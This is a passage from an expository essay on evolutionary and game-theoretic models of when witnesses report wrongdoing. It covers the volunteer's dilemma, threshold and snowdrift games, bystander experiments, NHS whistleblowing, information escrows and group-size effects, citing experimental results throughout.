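Much larger groups depart further from the formula. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people each make one decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three, close to the predicted 29 per cent. In the group of about 100, 21 per cent volunteered, though the prediction was less than 1 per cent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none. There was only one group at each cost for the two largest sizes, but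 luck is not a plausible explanation for their success when a fifth of a hundred people volunteered.

However, these people decided only once, with no chance to learn, so their choices show where a population starts, whereas x* is the share at which it settles after its members have compared payoffs. The 20 rounds that Goeree and colleagues ran are better evidence of where a population settles, and the results still contradict the formula's prediction about silence.

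### Some witnesses never help

In those experiments, everyone received money when someone volunteered. A bystander in the street usually gains only the knowledge that the victim is safe, and people differ in how much they value that. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, designed an experiment with bystanders like these. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second. One, two or four bystanders each chose how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. The first to help gave up 4 points and stopped the victim's loss, and no bystander earned anything from it.

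| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 60.7% | 17.9% | 11.1% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| Victims who received help | 75% | 92.9% | 98.2% |

Most of the change between the columns comes from people who waited, apparently in the hope that someone else would pay. Psychologists often attribute the bystander effect to uncertainty about whether the victim needs help, fear of looking foolish, or feeling less responsible in a crowd. Here everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing, which rules out the first two. Feeling less responsible could explain why people refuse to help, but it doesn't easily explain why they wait before offering to help.

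The victims nevertheless did better with more bystanders. Campos-Mercade attributes this to the about 30 per cent of bystanders who never help, whoever else is present. The chance that every bystander is one of them is 30 per cent with one bystander, 9 per cent with two and less than 1 per cent with four, which is close to the shares of victims who got no help. Mistakes explain the result less well, because 86 per cent of the decisions by lone bystanders were to help at once or never, the only two choices that make sense for someone alone.

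The replicator model can include such people as a fixed share s of the population who get no benefit from stopping the harm. Reporting always gains them −c, so they stay silent. The others report more often to make up for it, until the whole population reaches the old x*, but in small groups there may be too few of them to reach it. With s = 0.3 and c equal to a tenth of the benefit, the chance of silence is 30 per cent for one witness, 9 per cent for two and 3.2 per cent for three, but 7.7 per cent for ten. Extra witnesses at first lower the chance of silence because it becomes more likely that somebody cares, but further witnesses raise it because those who care begin to rely on one another. Campos-Mercade similarly concludes that victims should prefer small groups when almost all bystanders are willing to help and larger ones when many are not.

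In real conflicts, too, someone is more likely to help when more people are present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public conflicts filmed by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. They counted an intervention when a bystander calmed or held back an aggressor, blocked contact between the parties, or comforted or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of this by 1.10. Earlier estimates from case files and observers in bars ranged from about 11 to 74 per cent, but those methods probably miss much of what happens in a confused fight.

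The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom 3.8 intervened. The formula can match the 9 per cent of conflicts in which nobody helped if intervening takes away about a tenth of the benefit, but it then predicts only 2.2 interveners. One reason may be that one person often can't stop a fight, in which case these conflicts are not volunteer's dilemmas. Calling the police is closer to the game than stepping between two fighters, but the cameras were not set up to count calls.

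There is therefore good evidence, at least from small groups, that a smaller share of members report as group size increases, but not that silence becomes more likely. Mistakes and differences among members protect large human groups from silence, but a population of very similar agents who rarely err would have neither protection.

### Sharing the cost

So far every reporter has borne the full cost of reporting. If reporters can split it, each bears less when others report too. Biologists call this the snowdrift game, after drivers stuck behind a snowdrift who share the shovelling if more than one gets out. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) analyses the shared cost for rational players, and *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) analyses it for evolving populations.

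With an equal split, a witness who joins k other reporters pays c/(k + 1), so the gains are

b − c, −c/2, −c/3, …, −c/N

The signs are the same as before. The population still settles at a mixture, and universal reporting is still unstable, though only by c/N. Averaging the gains over randomly formed groups gives

g(x) = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/(Nx)

If a lone reporter bears a loss equal to a tenth of the benefit, splitting that loss among everyone who reports raises the stable share of witnesses who report from 0.68 to 0.80 in groups of three, and from 0.23 to 0.32 in groups of ten. The chance that nobody reports is much lower when the loss is split, but it still rises with the number of witnesses.

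Each reporter's cost can also fall faster, as more people report, than it would if they split a fixed cost equally. An employer can retaliate against one whistle-blower more easily than against ten, and ten are harder to disbelieve. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, mention Psst, a non-profit that lawyers founded to help whistle-blowers come forward together. In their model the benefit is 1 and each of k reporters bears a cost of c^k. At c = 0.1, a lone reporter bears a cost of a tenth of the benefit, two bear a hundredth each and three a thousandth each. The table shows how often nobody reports under the three arrangements.

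| Witnesses | Everyone pays in full | Equal split | Cost of c^k each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.28% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.85% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 0.0001% |

In the last column, larger groups are safer, but only because c is low, which makes the cost of reporting shrink very quickly as reporters join. At c = 0.8 it shrinks slowly, and the chance of silence again rises with group size, from 58 per cent with two witnesses to 66 per cent with three. Universal reporting remains unstable whatever the value of c, since the last reporter still bears a small cost for a report that changes nothing.

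### Unequal costs

Witnesses may also differ in how much they lose by reporting. Suppose there are two, each of whom gains 10 points if either reports, and the first loses 1 point by reporting while the second loses 4. For both to be indifferent between reporting and silence, the first must report 60 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The witness with more to lose reports more often because each one's rate depends on the other's loss. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, found that experimental behaviour contradicted this odd prediction and agreed better with Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria.

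Evolution gives a further reason to doubt the prediction, because the mixture is unstable if agents know which role they are in and behaviour in each role changes with its own payoffs. If slightly more than 60 per cent of the witnesses who lose less by reporting do report, the others do better by staying silent. As they fall silent, the witnesses who lose less gain still more from reporting. Eventually, all the witnesses who lose less report and all the others stay silent. This pure norm is evolutionarily stable without punishment. The wasteful opposite, in which only the witness who loses more reports, is also stable, but fewer starting points lead to it. In the repeated experiment with pairs, the player who lost less by volunteering was also more likely to volunteer.

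Often a witness knows only her own cost. She can then follow a cutoff rule and report whenever her cost is below some level t. At equilibrium, a witness whose cost is exactly t must be indifferent, so t equals b times the chance that all her colleagues have higher costs. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and b, this means

t/b = (1 − t/b)^(N−1)

The cutoff is 50 per cent of the benefit for two witnesses, 38 per cent for three and 18 per cent for ten. A lone witness always reports, but nobody reports in 25 per cent of pairs, 24 per cent of groups of three and 14 per cent of groups of ten. Adding a second witness therefore makes a report less likely, and adding more gradually makes it more likely again. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that when costs differ, the chance of success can both fall and rise with group size, but the average payoff never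 falls. As the group grows, every member's expected payoff approaches that of a lone witness with the lowest possible cost, because a large group nearly always includes someone who can report at almost no cost.

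## When several reports are needed

An investigator may dismiss a single complaint as a grudge and act only when others tell the same story. Suppose the investigator acts if at least M of the N witnesses report, where M can be any number from 1 to N, and that this action gives every witness the benefit b. As before, each reporter loses c, which is smaller than b, whether or not the investigator acts.

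A witness is now pivotal when exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 report. Her gain from reporting is b − c in that case and −c in every other. Averaged over randomly formed groups, it is

g(x) = b · C(N−1, M−1) · x^(M−1) · (1 − x)^(N−M) − c

The first term is b times the chance of being pivotal, also called the pivot probability.

If more than one report is needed (M > 1), a lone reporter among silent agents loses c, so universal silence is stable however large the benefit. Universal reporting is stable only when M = N, because with any lower threshold one agent could stay silent and still get the benefit. When M = N, the population moves to universal silence if the share of reporters, x, starts below (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and to universal reporting if it starts above.

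For a threshold M between 1 and N, the pivot probability is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. It has a single peak at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), where the average number of reporting colleagues is M − 1. If c/b is below the peak value, there is an unstable rest point to the left of the peak and a stable mixture to the right, as in the two-out-of-three game. If c/b is above the peak value, reporting dies out from any starting point.

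### Why middling thresholds are hardest

The highest pivot probability is therefore the upper limit on c/b. The table lists this limit for groups of ten, and the outcome when c is a tenth of b.

| Reports needed (M) | Ceiling on c/b | Tipping point | Share who report once the norm is established | Groups that get enough reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0.23 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 91% |
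| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 93% |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 100% |

The ceiling is lowest in the middle because the number of reporting colleagues is hardest to predict there. That number varies a lot between groups when about half of people report, but is similar in most groups when nearly everyone or hardly anyone does. With M = 5, an average of four of a witness's nine colleagues report at the peak, but exactly four report only 26 per cent of the time.

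This can make a stricter rule work better than a laxer one. If c is three tenths of b, thresholds from four to seven always end in silence, but a threshold of nine can sustain a mixture in which 95 per cent report. De Jaegher (2020) proved more generally, in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, that when the cost is high enough, cooperation can evolve at low and high thresholds but not at those in between. De Jaegher links this result to the idea, found in Kropotkin's writings, that harsh conditions make animals cooperate. For example, joint hunting can be worthwhile when the prey is larger and takes more hunters to catch, even if it was not worthwhile for smaller prey.

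An organisation should not necessarily ask for nine reports, because at the same cost the nine-report norm collapses unless 80 per cent of the population already report, while a two-report norm needs only 5 per cent. De Jaegher treats all starting shares as equally likely, which gives the nine-report norm a one-in-five chance of evolving. A new norm normally starts with few followers, so its real chance is much lower. At lower costs, where every threshold can sustain some reporting, the effect of raising M depends on the measure of success. In the table, raising M from five to nine means that more groups get enough reports, but it also nearly triples the tipping point.

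The result also assumes random grouping. De Jaegher cites simulations in which individuals interact with their neighbours instead. Cooperation in those simulations was highest at intermediate thresholds, probably because cooperators benefit most from being near one another at those thresholds.

### When failed reports bring retaliation

So far a report has had the same cost whether it succeeds or fails, but retaliation can raise the cost of a failed report. Peña and colleagues show that the list of possible outcomes is the same for any positive costs, however they vary with the number of reporters. For thresholds between 1 and N, a stable mixture still exists alongside universal silence when costs are below a critical level.

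But retaliation does raise the tipping point. Suppose groups have ten members, M = 5 and c = 0.1b, and anyone who reports when fewer than five do loses a further 0.3b. The tipping point rises from 0.23 to 0.40, while the stable share of reporters falls only from 0.67 to 0.65. Retaliation therefore mainly makes the norm harder to establish. Once the norm is established, few reports fail, so the threat has little effect.

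The sharp threshold is also a simplification. *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* (Cuaresma, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which each additional helper raises the chance of success. A lone helper gains from helping if the first increase is larger than c/b. So if c is a tenth of b, universal silence is unstable when a single report has more than a one-in-ten chance of bringing action. A reporting norm can therefore start if the authority occasionally acts on one report, even if it usually waits for more.

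### When extra reports still add something

In the threshold game, reports beyond the M-th add nothing. This assumption is often too pessimistic, since a fourth witness can strengthen a case that three have opened. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia, where two drive the prey towards one or two others lying in wait. The hunt is impossible with two lionesses, works with three and works even better with four.

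In their model, the N-person stag hunt, each cooperator contributes c. If at least M contribute, a factor F multiplies the total and all N members share it equally. If fewer than M contribute, the contributions are lost. Let v = Fc/N, which is what each contribution is worth to each member once the threshold is met. For witnesses, the gains from reporting are

- −c if fewer than M − 1 colleagues report,
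- Mv − c if exactly M − 1 do, because the M-th report releases the value of all M at once,
- v − c if M or more do.

Universal silence is still stable for every M above one, at least when the population is large. Universal reporting is now stable for any threshold if v is greater than c, because an additional report leaves the reporter better off even when everyone else has reported.

If v is less than c, universal reporting is unstable, but a mixture of reporters and non-reporters may survive. For N = 10 and M = 5, this mixture exists when v is between 0.58c and c. At v = 0.8c, the population settles at 71 per cent reporters if more than 35 per cent report at the start. Without a threshold, the same value of v would always lead to silence, because each report would bring the witness who makes it only v, which is less than c. With the threshold, the first four reports bring no benefit until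 there is a fifth, so the fifth is worth 5v, or 4c, to the witness who makes it, and that witness has a reason to report.

Pacheco and colleagues also found that small populations favour cooperation much less. Strategies spread by comparison of payoffs, and within any one group a silent agent always earns c more than a reporter. If the whole population is a single group, silence therefore spreads whatever the values of F and M. This effect weakens as the population grows, because reporters and silent agents are more often in different groups. Without a threshold, and with N = 10 and v = 1.2c, reporting spreads only in populations of more than 55. With M = 5 and a population of 20, reporting has an advantage only when about half the agents already report.

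### Colleagues' support in the health service

In these games, the authority acts automatically once it receives M reports. In a hospital, managers decide whom to believe, and witnesses who back a colleague's report may come under suspicion themselves. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) centres its model on these witnesses. The trusts that run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have faced repeated public inquiries into ignored warnings. After consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies and reported a nurse, executives sent them into mediation with her and made them apologise to her in writing.

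In the model, a whistleblower reports a violation, and each colleague forms a private and slightly inaccurate impression of how serious it is. Each colleague then backs the report, stays silent or actively works against the whistleblower. Management sees how many colleagues back the report and decides whether to uphold it. If we ignore active opposition, a colleague's payoffs are as follows.

| | Management upholds the report | Management rejects it |
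|---|---|---|
| Colleague backs it | credit that grows with the severity, less the effort of testifying and the harm if investigators turn to the witness's own conduct | loss of effort and reputation |
| Colleague stays silent | nothing | favour with management, less the risk of later exposure as a bystander |

Colleagues back the report if the violation seems more serious than some cutoff θ*. Let s be the share of colleagues whose backing management requires, V the credit per unit of severity, t the effort of testifying and h the expected harm from scrutiny of the witness. Let D be how much worse a supporter does than a silent colleague when management rejects the report. Then

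θ* = [t + h + D · s/(1 − s)] / V

The fraction s/(1 − s) comes from the colleague whose impression lies at the cutoff. She can't tell whether her colleagues think the violation more or less serious than she does, so she considers every level of support equally likely and puts the chance of success at 1 − s. With t = 1, h = 3, D = 2 and V = 1, colleagues back reports of violations above severity 6 if management requires support from half of them. If it requires 80 per cent, the cutoff is 12.

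The threshold game with M above one can have two stable outcomes, but the model has a single equilibrium because colleagues' impressions differ slightly. Economists call games with this kind of private information global games.

Ercole draws several conclusions from the formula. Laws that protect whistleblowers don't change their colleagues' willingness to support them, because the formula doesn't include the punishment a whistleblower faces. Britain's main reforms since the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 have been of this kind. Legal penalties for managers who reject valid reports affect the cutoff only through s, and have little effect if rejected reports are seldom discovered. An amnesty for colleagues who testify would remove h, which in the example lowers the cutoff from 6 to 3. Competition law provides a precedent, since the first cartel member to cooperate with investigators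 can receive immunity.

Some colleagues not only stay silent but also file complaints against the whistleblower. These complaints leave a paper trail, so a sufficiently credible risk of exposure can make filing them irrational for everyone, however confident they are of success. Silence leaves no such trail, so it is harder to deter. Colleagues who coordinate their complaints are a separate problem, and Ercole recommends promptly investigating the suspected collusion itself.

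Staff turnover makes matters worse because a new manager inherits files marked "unsubstantiated" without knowing whether anyone investigated. Suppose that half of all reports get a real investigation, and that 80 per cent of reports are genuine in a trust with a good reporting culture and 20 per cent in one with a bad culture. For each such file, the manager should multiply the odds that the culture is good by (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.1), or two thirds. A manager who starts at even odds and reads five of these files ends up about 12 per cent confident that the culture is good. Ercole proposes that each trust publish what became of every report, including whether harm followed, so that later managers can recognise reports that were wrongly rejected.

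The argument offers a possible explanation for the pattern in the inquiries. Ercole did not estimate the parameters and notes that no usable data exist for doing so. Simpler explanations, such as managers protecting their own reputations, also fit the inquiries' findings. Whistleblower protection can't win backing for a report that colleagues would have abandoned, but it may prompt reports that they would have backed, and those could succeed. Protection produces more reports without any more upheld ones only where colleagues back no reports at all.

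The model also leaves out free riding, because a silent colleague gets nothing when management upholds a report. In the threshold game, every witness benefits whether or not they report. If colleagues also value a safer ward for its own sake, some will hope that others testify, even with an amnesty.

### Holding a report until another matches it

A witness would take less of a risk if she knew that others were willing to report. Species from bacteria to humans use public signals to solve a similar problem, which Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) model in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*. Witnesses to misconduct may not be able to signal safely, but an information escrow lets them find out privately whether others are willing to report.

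An information escrow is a trusted intermediary that holds a report and forwards it only under conditions fixed in advance. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose one for victims of sexual harassment, who could deposit an allegation to be forwarded only if someone else accuses the same person. They describe the victims' situation as a stag hunt, made harder because a victim often doesn't know whether there are others. The first accuser risks retaliation and disbelief, and may be unsure whether what happened to her counts as harassment. With an escrow, she doesn't face the accused alone, and a match shows her that someone else also found the conduct wrong. A match also makes both allegations more credible, because the accusers couldn't have copied each other without colluding.

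In the threshold game, a reporter with an ideal escrow incurs c only if at least M people report. The gains become 0 for every k below M − 1, b − c at M − 1 and −c above it. Peña and colleagues analyse games with these gains, which economists had studied earlier. The first nonzero gain is now positive, so universal silence is unstable. With N = 10, M = 5 and c a tenth of b, the tipping point at 0.23 disappears. The escrow removes the risk of going first but not the incentive to free ride, so the population still settles at about 67 per cent reporters.

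Real deposits take some effort and carry some risk of a leak. If making one lowers the depositor's payoff by even a hundredth of b, silence is stable again. The norm then spreads only if enough of the population already use the escrow, which means 11 per cent when five reports are needed (M = 5) and about one in 800 when two are needed (M = 2).

Ayres and Unkovic also favour a low trigger, based on a simulation of professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain directly without an escrow. With one, 5 per cent of these direct complainants would use it instead, as would 15 per cent of victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. With a trigger of two, the share of harassers who faced an investigation rose from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent, and about three quarters of deposits were never matched. With a trigger of three, 97 per cent were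 never matched, and harassers were slightly less likely to face an investigation than without any escrow.

The simulation can show when an escrow could help but not how much, because its parameters came from informal questions to professors and students, and the benefit is sensitive to some of them. The benefit disappears if about 30 per cent of the victims who would have complained directly use the escrow instead. If 70 per cent of victims would have complained directly, the escrow does slight harm even at the original rate of switching, because it delays or withholds complaints that would have led to an investigation. The assumed mix of offenders matters less. A professor who harasses only one student is safer with an escrow, since no second complaint can match the first, but such professors would have to make up about nine tenths of all harassers for the average effect to turn negative.

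Escrows also create risks for people who are falsely accused. Having other accusers protects liars as well as honest people, and two people can collude to deposit matching stories. A deposit preserves the accuser's account for years, while the accused learns of it only after memories and alibis have faded. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts too, though this can't help someone who doesn't expect an accusation. Investigators might also start discounting any complaint that arrives alone, which would in effect raise M for everyone who doesn't use the escrow. To limit the number of complaints that sit unseen in escrow, the proposal lets depositors file a direct complaint at any time.

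No allegation escrow was operating when Ayres and Unkovic wrote, but they describe escrows for other purposes, which had very mixed results. A dating escrow at Yale in 2004 produced 856 matches after 773 people entered 5,143 names. Nebraska offered an escrow to people in civil lawsuits over money. It would announce a settlement if the two sides' secret offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled, apparently because the other side rarely made an offer.

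## What changes when the group grows

Larger teams usually have more witnesses to each unsafe action, which can affect a reporting norm in two ways. The payoffs may depend on N, for example because the witnesses divide a fixed reward. Even if they don't, a witness in a larger group has more colleagues, so more of them report at any given share x. These effects can oppose each other, and people who disagree about whether large groups cooperate less are often thinking of different effects.

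### Benefits that members divide

The standard model of a divided benefit is the linear public goods game. Each of N members contributes either c or nothing. A factor r, larger than 1, multiplies the total, and all N members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. The contributor gets back only rc/N of the rc that a contribution produces, so the gain from contributing is

d_k = c(r/N − 1)

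for every k. Because the gain doesn't depend on what the others do, contributing spreads from any starting share if r exceeds N and dies out if r is below N. With r = 3, contributing is stable in pairs but dies out in groups of four, although each member would earn 2c if all contributed and nothing if nobody did.

Many benefits don't shrink when more people share them. If a report gets a faulty system shut down, for example, every witness is safer. If each report is worth v to every member, the gain from reporting is v − c, which doesn't depend on N. Economists call the fraction of a contribution that returns to the contributor the marginal per capita return (MPCR). It is r/N when members divide the benefit and v/c when each member gets the full benefit.

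Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups will rarely provide collective goods, because each member's benefit is too small to justify contributing. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues point out in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* that this argument depends on the marginal per capita return (MPCR) becoming very small in large groups. The MPCR does shrink this way if the multiplier r stays fixed while N grows, but not if each report is worth the same to every member regardless of group size.

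Olson also contrasted large groups with small ones that succeed, and the linear game supports this contrast only if r lies between the two group sizes. With r = 5, contributing dies out both in a group of ten and in a group of a thousand, though it dies out faster in the larger group because the MPCR is lower.

### More colleagues, same payoffs

We can isolate the effect of having more colleagues by keeping the gains d_0, d_1, d_2 and so on at their old values and adding one entry to the end of the sequence for each new member. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) proves that every interior rest point, stable or unstable, then lies at a lower share of followers in a larger group, under two main conditions. The payoffs for a given number of reporting colleagues must not depend on N, and the game must have the same number of interior rest points at every group size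 compared.

The proof starts from an identity that links the gain functions of neighbouring group sizes:

g_N(x) = g_(N+1)(x) − (x/N) g′_(N+1)(x)

Here g′ is the slope of the gain function. At a rest point of the larger group, g_(N+1) is zero, so g_N has the opposite sign to the slope. If the rest point is stable, the slope is negative and g_N is positive. Reporting is still advantageous in the smaller group at that share of reporters, so it keeps spreading and settles at a higher share. If the rest point is unstable, the slope is positive and g_N is negative. Reporting then declines in the smaller group from that share, so the smaller group needs a higher starting share for reporting to spread.

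The table shows both movements in the game where two reports are needed, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Witnesses (N) | Tipping point | Stable share who report | Groups that get two reports | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 88% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 69% | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 56% | 1.49 |

In a population of 1,000, about 210 agents must report before the norm spreads in groups of three, but only about 60 in groups of ten. A witness needs one reporting colleague to make her own report count, and she is more likely to find one among nine colleagues than among two. At the tipping point, the average group contains about 0.6 reporters in all three rows.

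Once the norm is established, larger groups fail more often. A witness with nine colleagues can more often rely on two of them to report, so fewer agents report. The chance of two reports keeps falling as groups grow, towards about 45 per cent.

Peña and Nöldeke count the lower tipping point in larger groups as a positive effect of group size, because the norm can take hold from a wider range of starting shares. That is fair for a norm that is not yet established. The survival of an existing norm depends on the distance between the two rest points, which shrinks from 58 percentage points in groups of three to 12 in groups of ten. However, reporters also make up a smaller share of the population in larger groups, and at any of these sizes roughly two thirds to three quarters of them must stop reporting to end the norm. The effect of group size on the norm's resistance to a shock therefore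 depends on whether the shock affects a fixed share of the population or a fixed share of the reporters.

Games with a single interior rest point show only one of the two effects. If one report is enough, the stable share of reporters falls as N grows, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If each report is worth more than the last, the only interior rest point is a tipping point, and the norm is easier to establish in larger groups. In the three-witness example, where successive reports were worth 4, 8 and 16 points and each witness gave up 9 points to report, half the population had to report to reach the tipping point. Adding a fourth witness, with a fourth report also worth 16 points, lowers that share to 34 per cent.

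Peña and Nöldeke connect these cases to animal behaviour. Animals often spend less time watching for predators in larger groups, because others are watching too. Bark beetles, by contrast, can overcome a tree's defences only if enough of them attack together, so a larger group can make an attack worthwhile.

The condition on the number of rest points matters because that number can fall as the group grows. If the added gains bring no new change of sign, the group can lose rest points in pairs but cannot gain any. For example, if the cost in the two-report game rises from 1 to 1.2, a stable mixture exists only in groups of up to seven. In groups of eight, the chance of being pivotal never reaches the required 40 per cent, so reporting dies out from any starting share and the larger group has no compensating advantage.

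### When the rule or the reward depends on N

The theorem doesn't apply if the number of reports needed grows with the group. Suppose a majority must report, again with b = 3 and c = 1. In groups of three, two reports are needed and the rest points are 0.21 and 0.79, as before. In groups of five, three are needed and the rest points move to 0.38 and 0.62, so the tipping point rises instead of falling. In groups of seven, reporting has a lower payoff than not reporting, whatever the share of reporters. An organisation with growing teams therefore makes the norm easier to start if it keeps asking for two reports, but asking for a majority makes it harder to start and may end it.

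Dividing a fixed benefit among more witnesses has a similar result. Three witnesses who get 3 points each receive 9 in total. If larger groups divide the same 9 points and two reports are still enough, the norm disappears by N = 5.

In less extreme cases, Peña and Nöldeke show that the stable share still falls with group size whenever the gains shrink as N grows. The tipping point can move either way, because more members lower it while smaller gains raise it. One of their examples requires three contributions at a cost of 1 each. Going from four members to five lowers the tipping point from 0.31 to 0.29 when the total benefit is 20, but raises it from 0.40 to 0.42 when the total benefit is 14.

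### Groups of different sizes

Real groups also vary in size, so the average group size can understate the size that agents experience. If half of all groups have two members and half have eight, the average group has five. But 80 per cent of agents are in groups of eight, so the average size that agents experience is 6.8. In general, this figure equals the average group size plus the variance in group size divided by the average group size.

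In *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, Peña and Nöldeke (2016) separate these two averages. They assume that payoffs don't depend directly on N and that an agent behaves the same way in groups of every size. Their results depend on the shape of the gain sequence, which is convex if the differences between successive gains never decrease and concave if they never increase.

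- If agents experience more varied sizes with the same average experienced size, reporting becomes more attractive when the gains are convex and less attractive when they are concave.
- If the groups themselves become more varied with the same ordinary average, agents also find themselves in larger groups on average. Reporting then surely becomes more attractive only if the gains are both convex and rising, and less attractive only if they are both concave and falling.

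The volunteer's dilemma lies between these cases because its gains are convex but falling. If c is a tenth of b, replacing groups of five with equal numbers of pairs and groups of eight raises the stable share of reporters from 44 to 52 per cent. Groups of eight then almost always contain a reporter, so a report makes a difference mainly in pairs, where there is only one colleague to rely on. If c is half of b, the same change lowers the stable share from 16 to 12 per cent. Reporters are then rare enough that groups of five often have none, while after the change most agents are in groups of eight, where a colleague is more likely to report.

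Rules that require several reports have gains that are neither convex nor concave, so the results don't cover them. Under these rules, variation in group size can considerably reduce the stable share. In the two-report game with b = 3 and c = 1, replacing groups of five with the same mix of pairs and eights cuts it from 41 to 20 per cent, while the tipping point stays at about 12 per cent. In any game where d_0 isn't zero, variation doesn't affect whether a rare reporter can invade a silent population, because a reporter without reporting colleagues gains d_0 in a group of any size.

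Agents may also choose how much effort to make, such as how thoroughly to document what they saw. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (Brännström, Gross and colleagues, 2018) studies games of this kind, in which a uniform population sometimes splits into agents who contribute a lot and agents who contribute almost nothing. In one simulation, the population split when agents always met in pairs, but not when they were equally likely to play in groups of one or three. So variation in group size can protect a norm of moderate effort, at least in games where benefits and costs simply add up. Brännström and colleagues mention that group size can vary because some agents decline to take part.

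### Agents who can opt out

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds the option of not playing to the linear public goods game. Each of N randomly chosen agents can contribute, take part without contributing, or opt out for a small but certain payoff σ. The S agents who take part share the multiplied contributions. If only one agent takes part, that agent also gets σ.

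The gain from contributing rather than free riding is now c(r/S − 1), so it depends on how many agents take part. Suppose r = 3 and N = 5. If everyone takes part, a contributor gets back 60 per cent of the contribution and would do better by free riding. If only two take part, the contributor gets back 150 per cent. In randomly formed groups, contributing yields more on average than free riding once more than about 46 per cent of the population opts out.

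This produces a cycle. When most agents contribute, free riders earn more and spread. As they become common, the shared pot shrinks until agents do better by opting out than by taking part. As more agents opt out, the groups get smaller, and in small groups contributing is worthwhile again. Contributors then spread and attract participants, the groups grow, and free riders return.

The cycle occurs only if r is above 2, because otherwise free riding does at least as well as contributing, even in pairs. It also requires σ to be between zero, the payoff in a group of free riders, and (r − 1)c, the payoff in a group of contributors.

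The option to leave therefore keeps contributing from dying out, but it doesn't raise the long-run average payoff above σ, the payoff agents would get by never taking part. Under the replicator equation, the share of agents who opt out grows at a rate equal to σ minus the population's average payoff. This share returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so the population's average payoff over the cycle must equal σ.

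Letting agents leave a team can preserve the reporting norm only if the agents also divide the benefit. If each report were worth a fixed v to every witness, with v below c, reporting would do worse than silence in a pair just as it does in a large group, so letting agents leave would not help.

### What people do in larger groups

Most experiments on group size use the linear public goods game with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) below 1. A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the size of the group, so any difference between sizes must come from something other than monetary self-interest.

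Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.30 or 0.75. Larger groups contributed less efficiently when their size came with a lower MPCR, but Isaac and Walker found no effect of group size alone. If anything, the groups of 10 contributed more than the groups of 4 at the same MPCR. Critics replied that ten people are too few to behave like a large group.

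*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 new experiments with groups of up to 100. Most of the 1,908 students made one decision every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. Groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal per capita return (what each member gets back per unit contributed) was 0.30, but not when it was 0.75.

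Both studies repeated the game, so players could react to one another. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) avoided this by having each online participant decide only once. They used two games, each with a stake of 10 cents.

| | Public goods game, 4 players | Public goods game, 40 players | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Prisoner's dilemma, 11 players |
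|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Each player's payoff if all cooperate | 20 cents | $2.00 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Result | 39% of the money contributed | 69% contributed | 41% cooperated | 26% cooperated |

In the public goods game, each cent contributed returned half a cent to every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up 10 cents produced 30 cents for the other players to share. A cooperator lost 5 cents in the public goods game and 10 cents in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of group size. In the public goods game, however, larger groups could gain more in total.

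Concern for others explains half of this pattern. Suppose a player values a cent that goes to someone else at a fraction *a* of a cent of her own. In the public goods game, contributing is worthwhile for her if *a* exceeds 1/3 with four players, but only about 0.03 with forty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 30 cents go to others at either group size, so *a* must exceed 1/3 in both cases and cooperation should not have fallen. Barcelo and Capraro show that adding a dislike of unequal payoffs can account for the fall. They conclude that group size in itself discourages cooperation and that a growing benefit can outweigh this effect. The evidence that size discourages cooperation is weaker, since the drop in the prisoner's dilemma only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04).

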